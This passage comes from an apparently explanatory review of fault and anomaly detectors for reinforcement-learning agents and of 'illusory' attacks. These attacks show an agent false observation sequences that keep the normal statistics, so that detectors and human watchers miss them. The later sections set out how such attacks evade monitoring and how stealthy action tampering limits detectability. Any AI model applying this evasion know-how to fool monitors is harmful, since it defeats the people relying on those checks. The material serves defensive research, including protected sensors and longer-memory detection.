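Nasvytis and colleagues objected that earlier studies mostly used faults that were random from step to step or constant, whereas a smudged lens distorts a whole series of readings in a related way. In their tests, the agent lived with noise from the start. At a random moment, the noise became correlated over time:

$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. In a second version, each value depended on the one two steps back. They added the noise either to the observations or to the state itself, which makes it a semantic anomaly.

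DEXTER takes the last ten values of each sensor and computes hundreds of statistics from them, including the number of peaks and the frequency spectrum. An isolation forest then scores each sensor's statistics. It repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, which is fewer for unusual points. DEXTER averages the scores over all sensors.

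Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor with two. One is the average of the ten values. The other measures how close the latest value is to the previous nine:

$$s\cdot\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right).$$

They report about 600 times less computation than DEXTER, with training taking about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The table gives the lowest and highest areas under the ROC curve they list for each setting. CartPole is a cart that balances a pole, and Reacher is a robot arm.

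| Change | Environment | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | CartPole | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Correlated noise in observations | Reacher | 0.50–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Correlated noise in states | CartPole | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Correlated noise in states | Reacher | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Severe faults in actions or physics | Reacher | 0.56–0.99 | 0.62–0.88 | 0.65–0.72 |

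With correlated noise, DEEDEE's average is about 5 points higher than DEXTER's when the noise affects observations and 9 points higher when it affects states. Aljaafari and colleagues wonder why two such simple statistics detect correlation over time. A likely reason is that averaging reduces independent noise more than correlated noise. Ten independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1 mostly cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the noise is correlated as in the formula above but has the same overall size, the average has a standard deviation of 0.92. The second statistic responds too, since the sum in its exponent averages 18 for independent noise and about 4 for correlated noise. It also depends on order, because it treats the latest value differently from the others.

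For severe faults, PEDM is usually much better. A sudden push or a large error in the robot's actions makes a single transition look wrong, and PEDM can react within one to three steps in CartPole. DEXTER and DEEDEE can't detect the fault until their windows contain enough faulty steps. In all five CartPole faults that Nasvytis and colleagues tried, DEXTER did worse on the severe version than on the mild one, perhaps because the pole fell before the window had filled. They suggest combining the two approaches.

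Small differences in these results don't mean much. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on 100 additional episodes, and several of their scores for different faults are identical to two decimal places. They report a score of 0.88 for DEXTER on one severe fault in Reacher, for which Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.73.

Detection times are even harder to interpret. For one severe fault in Reacher, PEDM had an area under the curve of 0.98, so its scores separated faulty steps from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But with the CUSUM rule, it hardly ever raised an alarm before the episode ended. A few very high scores in ordinary play may have made its threshold too high to reach. DEXTER's faster alarms therefore partly reflect how the threshold was set.

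### A guarantee that faults can't provide

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guaranteed true positive rate. They train five conditional autoencoders, each of which reconstructs the next state given the current one, and record the reconstruction errors in the training environment. In use, the detector flags a transition if all five errors reach a threshold, set so that a chosen share $\delta$ of the recorded errors lies below it. The claimed true positive rate is $1-\delta$.

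The method behind this, conformal prediction, ranks a new error against recorded ones. If the new error comes from the same source as 1,000 recorded errors, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of falling in the top 5% is about 5%, whatever the distribution looks like. This limits how often the detector flags ordinary transitions, but it can't be used to predict how often the detector flags faulty ones, because the record contains none.

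For a claimed true positive rate of 95%, $\delta$ is 0.05, so the threshold lies above only 5% of the ordinary errors. With one autoencoder, the detector would flag about 95% of ordinary transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of faulty ones, if faults tend to produce errors at least as large as those from ordinary play. The detector is therefore guaranteed only to do no worse than flagging transitions at random. Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces the false alarms, as Prashant and colleagues intend, but it also removes the guarantee.

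For altered physics and disturbed actions, the detector's area under the curve was 0.73 to 0.81 in four environments, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. The detector would miss, at any setting, an attacker who produced transitions that the autoencoders reconstruct well.

### Scores that rise without a fault

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, took an idea from physics, where the laws of heat make some processes much likelier to run forwards than backwards. They trained one network to predict the next state from the current one and the action, and another to recover the current state from the next one and the action. Their score starts from the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

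$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

A robot's foot hitting the ground is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. The hope was that such difficulties would affect both networks equally and cancel out. The detector then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its ordinary average at the same time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

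This detector had the highest average area under the ROC curve of fifteen detectors, at 0.958, over six environments with ten separately trained policies in each. When set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of ordinary ones. It took less than 2 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

The idea from physics added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable area under the curve and raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. This may be because a fault that makes a transition equally unlikely in both directions leaves the difference unchanged. Most of the measured gain came from averaging. Using 20 steps instead of one added 0.040 to the area, while including the agent's actions added 0.010.

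Actions had seemed far more valuable in a pilot test, where they added 0.09. That test compared scores from before and after a fault began in the same episode. Mittag and colleagues warn that a learned model's error tends to grow late in an episode even without a fault, especially near the end or when the robot touches the ground. Their main tests therefore used matching time steps from undisturbed episodes for comparison, as OOD-RL-Bench does. In that earlier benchmark, this change lowered one detector's area from 0.90 to 0.54. In the new study, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect faults in episodes that had none.

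Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues compared steps before and after a fault in the same episode, so this effect could have inflated their results. The amount of any inflation depends on the environment, and is probably small for a cart that does the same thing throughout the episode.

Rising scores can also cause false alarms under the CUSUM rule. In the example above, suppose that ordinary scores climb from 0.40 to 0.50 towards the end of every episode. The running sum then grows by 0.05 per step and passes the threshold at the eleventh such step, even though there is no fault. Subtracting the average ordinary score for each time step would prevent this, but only if episodes follow a similar schedule. If a car reaches a junction after 200 steps on one trip and 900 on the next, there is no ordinary score for step 500 to subtract.

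## Attacks that keep the observed statistics normal

An attacker who can replace every observation may be able to evade even a sequence detector by showing the agent a false sequence that obeys the ordinary rules. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this an illusory attack. The attacker limits how much the statistics of the whole sequence change, rather than how much each observation changes, as a perturbation budget would.

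Let $P$ be the distribution of the agent's trajectories without an attack, and $Q_\nu$ the distribution when an attacker follows the strategy $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack lowers the agent's expected reward as far as possible while keeping

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

If $\epsilon = 0$ and the attacker still alters something, the attack is a perfect illusory attack. The hypothesis-testing bound implies that a detector that has only the observations and actions can't beat chance against such an attack, however many episodes it records.

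In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole, the pole might start leaning slightly to the right. The attacker shows the agent a pole leaning equally far to the left, which is just as common at the start of an episode. From then on, the attacker shows how this imaginary pole would respond to the agent's pushes. The agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over. Every observation and every transition between observations is ordinary.

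If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 instead of zero, 100 independent episodes have a total divergence of 1.0, and no detector can catch more than 71% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. An attacker who plans to continue for many episodes therefore needs a smaller $\epsilon$. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how many episodes the defender can collect, so the attacker has to guess how small $\epsilon$ must be.

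### A one-step example

In the simplest case they describe, an episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent picks one of two actions, collects a reward, and the episode ends. Each state has a different right action. The returns in the paper imply a reward of 2 for the right action in A and 1/2 in B, if a wrong action earns nothing. Without an attack, the agent's expected return is

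$$\tfrac13\cdot 2 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = 1.$$

An attacker who doesn't care about detection always shows the agent the wrong state. The agent then always picks the wrong action, and its return is 0. Each observation looks normal on its own, since A and B are both genuine states. But the agent observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third. A rule that flags a batch of 30 episodes if at least 15 of them begin with A would catch this attack 98% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

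The perfect illusory attack always deceives the agent in state A but only half the time in state B:

| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent observes A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, exactly as it would without an attack. The agent's expected return is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac16$. The attacker gives up 1/6 of a point per episode to remain undetectable.

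An attacker can also compromise between the two attacks. If the attacker deceives the agent in three quarters of the episodes that start in B, the return drops to 1/12 and the KL divergence is 0.057, compared with 0.231 for the attacker who always lies. This does half of the remaining damage with about a quarter of the divergence.

The example also depends on the agent not learning its reward. The perfect attack shows A only when the true state is B, so an agent that observes A expects a reward of 2 and always gets 0. Checking one such reward would expose the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent computes its reward from the same observations that the attacker controls, or gets it too late to prevent the damage. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that judges its progress by its own sensors, but less so for a business that counts its revenue at the end of each day.

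### Four simulated control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on CartPole, Pendulum (in which the agent swings a pendulum up and keeps it upright), Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They compared these attacks with two ordinary ones that limit only the size of each change, one of which works only in CartPole. The size limits were 0.05 and 0.2, relative to observations scaled by their largest value. For each setting, they ran 200 episodes with each of five random seeds.

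The detector used a dynamics model learned from unattacked play. It flagged an episode if a prediction was too far off, with the threshold set to flag 3% of unattacked episodes. It caught between 96% and 100% of ordinary attacks at a budget of 0.2, and between 76% and 100% at 0.05. It rarely flagged illusory attacks. The table gives the results for Pendulum, where rewards are negative and a lower number means more damage. "Added noise" is a defence that randomly disturbs the observations so that small alterations matter less.

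| Attack | Budget | Episodes flagged | Reward, no defence | Reward, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | −189 | – |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 96.2% | −797 | −408 |
| Illusory | 0.05 | 1.6% | −639 | −388 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97.7% | −1,387 | −1,188 |
| Illusory | 0.2 | 4.9% | −1,170 | −940 |
| Perfect illusory | no limit | 3.6% | −1,205 | −1,232 |

The detector flagged illusory attacks about as often as it flagged unattacked play. At a budget of 0.2, illusory attacks did 82% as much damage as the ordinary attack. Adding noise restored much of the reward at the smaller budget but little at the larger one, which supports Franzmeyer and colleagues' argument that defenses against large attacks need detection as well as robust policies.

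At a budget of 0.2, illusory attacks achieved 67% of the greatest damage on average across the tasks, compared with 87% for the ordinary attack that worked in every task. Perfect illusory attacks achieved 57%. In these, the attacker showed the agent a mirror image of the starting state, a method not designed to do as much harm as possible. It had little effect in Hopper, perhaps because the robot's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent observes.

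Franzmeyer and colleagues also report a score that counts the damage as zero in every episode the detector flags. The ordinary attacks look almost harmless by this measure. The score favors the detector, because an alarm in the last second can't undo an earlier crash, and because it doesn't penalize false alarms.

The low detection rates are weaker evidence that the learned attacks are undetectable than that the perfect ones are. In these simulators, the current state and the action fully determine the next state, so a detector with an exact model could catch even a tiny inconsistency. With a learned model, the detection threshold has to allow for the model's errors, and the learned attacks can go undetected if their inconsistencies are no larger than those errors. The network that Franzmeyer and colleagues describe for this model has only two hidden layers of ten units, so a more accurate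 model might catch learned attacks that theirs missed, but it could not catch a perfect attack, which contains no inconsistency.

Measuring the KL divergence directly would show how detectable the learned attacks are, but this is difficult when an observation has many readings. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a standard result that the error of a common kind of density estimate shrinks with the number of samples $N$ as $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 38 times as much in 17. A defender who tries to learn the distribution of normal observations from recorded play has the same problem.

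### Ten people watching videos

Ten graduate-level students, who didn't know the purpose of the study, watched introductory videos of unattacked CartPole and Pendulum episodes. They then watched a random mix of attacked and unattacked episodes and judged whether each one showed the same system as the introduction. They recognised ordinary attacks at a budget of 0.2 with high accuracy. They flagged illusory attacks as suspicious about as often as unattacked episodes, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

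Failing to find a significant difference in a study this small isn't evidence that the rates are equal. Suppose each of the ten students had judged four videos of each kind, and that people in general flag 10% of unattacked episodes and 25% of illusory ones. With 40 judgements of each kind, the usual test would miss this difference nearly 60% of the time. To show that the rates are about equal, a study has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. If both rates are near 10%, measuring the difference to within five percentage points takes about 280 independent judgements of each kind. Ten people can't easily supply that many, because judgements by the same person aren't independent.

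The study supports the weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that people find illusory attacks harder to detect than ordinary ones. Elsewhere, Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that people are *unable* to detect them in short sequences from simple tasks, which goes beyond the evidence. The students were also new to the two systems. An operator who had watched the same machine for years might notice more, though nobody could spot a perfect illusory attack from the altered observations alone.

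### What the attacker needs

A perfect illusory attack has to begin with the first observation if the environment is deterministic and the observations show its full state. Once the agent has received a true observation, that observation and the agent's next action determine what should follow, so the attacker can only show the true next observation or one that violates the environment's dynamics. The starting states must also vary, so that the attacker has a plausible false one to show. A perfect illusory attack is therefore impossible against a robot that always starts in the same pose in such an environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that perfect illusory attacks don't always exist. The attacker has more freedom in a random environment, because several different observations could plausibly come next.

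The attacker also has to know the environment's dynamics. In their experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the attacker the simulator's transition function. Someone attacking a real machine would have to model its dynamics, and any errors in the model would show up in the false observations. This may be feasible for a cart and pole, but for a car with cameras, the attacker would have to generate video in which other drivers react believably to everything the car does.

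Perfect illusory attacks also have no limit on perturbation size. An attacker who can change each pixel by only a few grey levels can't make a pole that leans right appear to lean left. However, the learned attacks don't always need a large perturbation budget. In Pendulum, the illusory attack with a budget of 0.05 did 74% as much damage as the ordinary one, although its results varied widely between runs.

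No experiment involved a physical machine. The four tasks have low-dimensional observations, and the attacker controlled every reading except in the tests of protected sensors described below. The theory shows that a perfect attack is undetectable under these conditions, but it does not show how often an attacker could meet them.

### Altering actions instead of observations

Earlier work had limited attacks by how detectable they are. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied an attacker who changes the agent's actions on their way to the environment. For example, the attacker might change an order for five units of stock to an order for three. The agent observes the true resulting state but not the altered action.

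They measure detectability by the information rate,

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\phi}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state if the agent's intended action $a$ goes through, $P^{\phi}$ is the distribution under the attack $\phi$, and the average is over the situations the agent meets while under attack. If a detector may raise only one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, its expected delay in catching the attack is at least about $\ln(\bar T)/I$ when $\bar T$ is large. CUSUM comes close to this limit if it adds up the right likelihood ratios.

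With an information rate of $I = 0.1$ and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the detection delay is about 92 steps. Allowing only one false alarm per million steps raises it to 138. Cutting the information rate to 0.01 while still allowing one false alarm per 10,000 steps raises it to 921. The detector eventually catches an attacker with any positive information rate, so the important question is how much damage the attacker can do before then.

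The two papers put the distributions in opposite orders. With Russo and Proutiere's order, the divergence is infinite if an attack can cause a transition that would otherwise be impossible. With Franzmeyer and colleagues' order, an attack that shows something impossible in 10% of episodes, and is otherwise indistinguishable from normal play, has a divergence of only 0.105. A detector could catch those episodes without any false alarms, so a small $\epsilon$ doesn't mean that every attacked episode looks normal.

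Russo and Proutiere tested their approach on a simulated warehouse with uncertain demand, comparing attacks that reduced the agent's reward by similar amounts. An attack limited by information rate took roughly three times as long to detect as one limited only by how far it changed each order. The stealthier attack chose its changes at random. This mixes several distributions of the next state, and the mixture can be closer to the distribution without an attack. Randomness also helped the attacker in linear control systems, where the attack can look like ordinary noise. In a two-dimensional example, the attacks that did more damage were also easier to detect.

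An attacker who changes actions can't lower the long-run reward without leaving some statistical trace. If $I = 0$, the next states follow the same distribution as they would if the intended actions had gone through. The long-run pattern of states and intended actions is then normal, and so is the long-run reward, which Russo and Proutiere calculate from those states and actions. An illusory attacker avoids this constraint because the damage happens in the true state, which the agent never observes.

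Russo and Proutiere also give a linear program that looks for the least detectable attack causing at least a given loss. A defender choosing between two policies with similar rewards could use it to find which one makes damaging attacks easier to detect. However, the program minimises an upper bound on $I$ instead of $I$ itself, so some other attack may be harder to detect than the one it finds.

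### Protected sensors and longer records

An agent can't expose a perfect illusory attack by making unexpected test movements, because the attacker works out how the imaginary system would respond to each one. To detect the attack, the agent needs information that the attacker doesn't control. In CartPole, Franzmeyer and colleagues protected either the cart readings or the pole readings from alteration. Agents trained against an attacker learned to use the protected readings. The pole readings improved performance more than the cart readings did, but the tests didn't measure whether the agents detected the attack.

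A protected sensor doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose that the agent in the one-step example has a second sensor, which identifies the true state correctly 80% of the time and which the attacker can't alter. Without an attack, the two readings agree in 80% of episodes. Under the perfect illusory attack, the main reading is true in only a third of episodes, so the share in which they agree is

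$$\tfrac13\cdot 0.8 + \tfrac23\cdot 0.2 = 0.4.$$

A few dozen episodes would be enough to detect that difference reliably. The attacker could lie less often to keep the agreement rate higher, but would then do less damage. The second sensor has to measure something relevant to the attacker's lie, so a protected thermometer wouldn't help an agent that balances a pole.

Longer records can help against imperfect attacks. Suppose that a sensor normally produces fair coin flips, and an attacker replaces them with the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, starting at a random point. Zeros and ones are still equally common, and so are the four possible pairs of neighbouring readings, so a detector that checks one transition at a time can't do better than chance. But in the attacker's sequence, each reading differs from the one two steps earlier. The probability that twelve fair coin flips would do the same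 is only $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so a detector with a longer memory would catch the attack almost immediately.

Franzmeyer and colleagues define a weaker kind of illusion that preserves the normal dependence between observations only over a fixed number of steps. They expect it to be useful to attackers because checking for longer patterns can require a lot of data. A defender who doesn't know which pattern to look for has to test for many, and each extra test raises the risk of false alarms.

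Later sequence detectors such as DEXTER and DEEDEE were tested on faults, not attackers, so they offer little evidence on how well this would work. Some use ten or more steps of history, so they might catch an attacker who preserves only one-step transitions. A test would have to let the attacker preserve the longer patterns too and measure how much damage the attack could still do.
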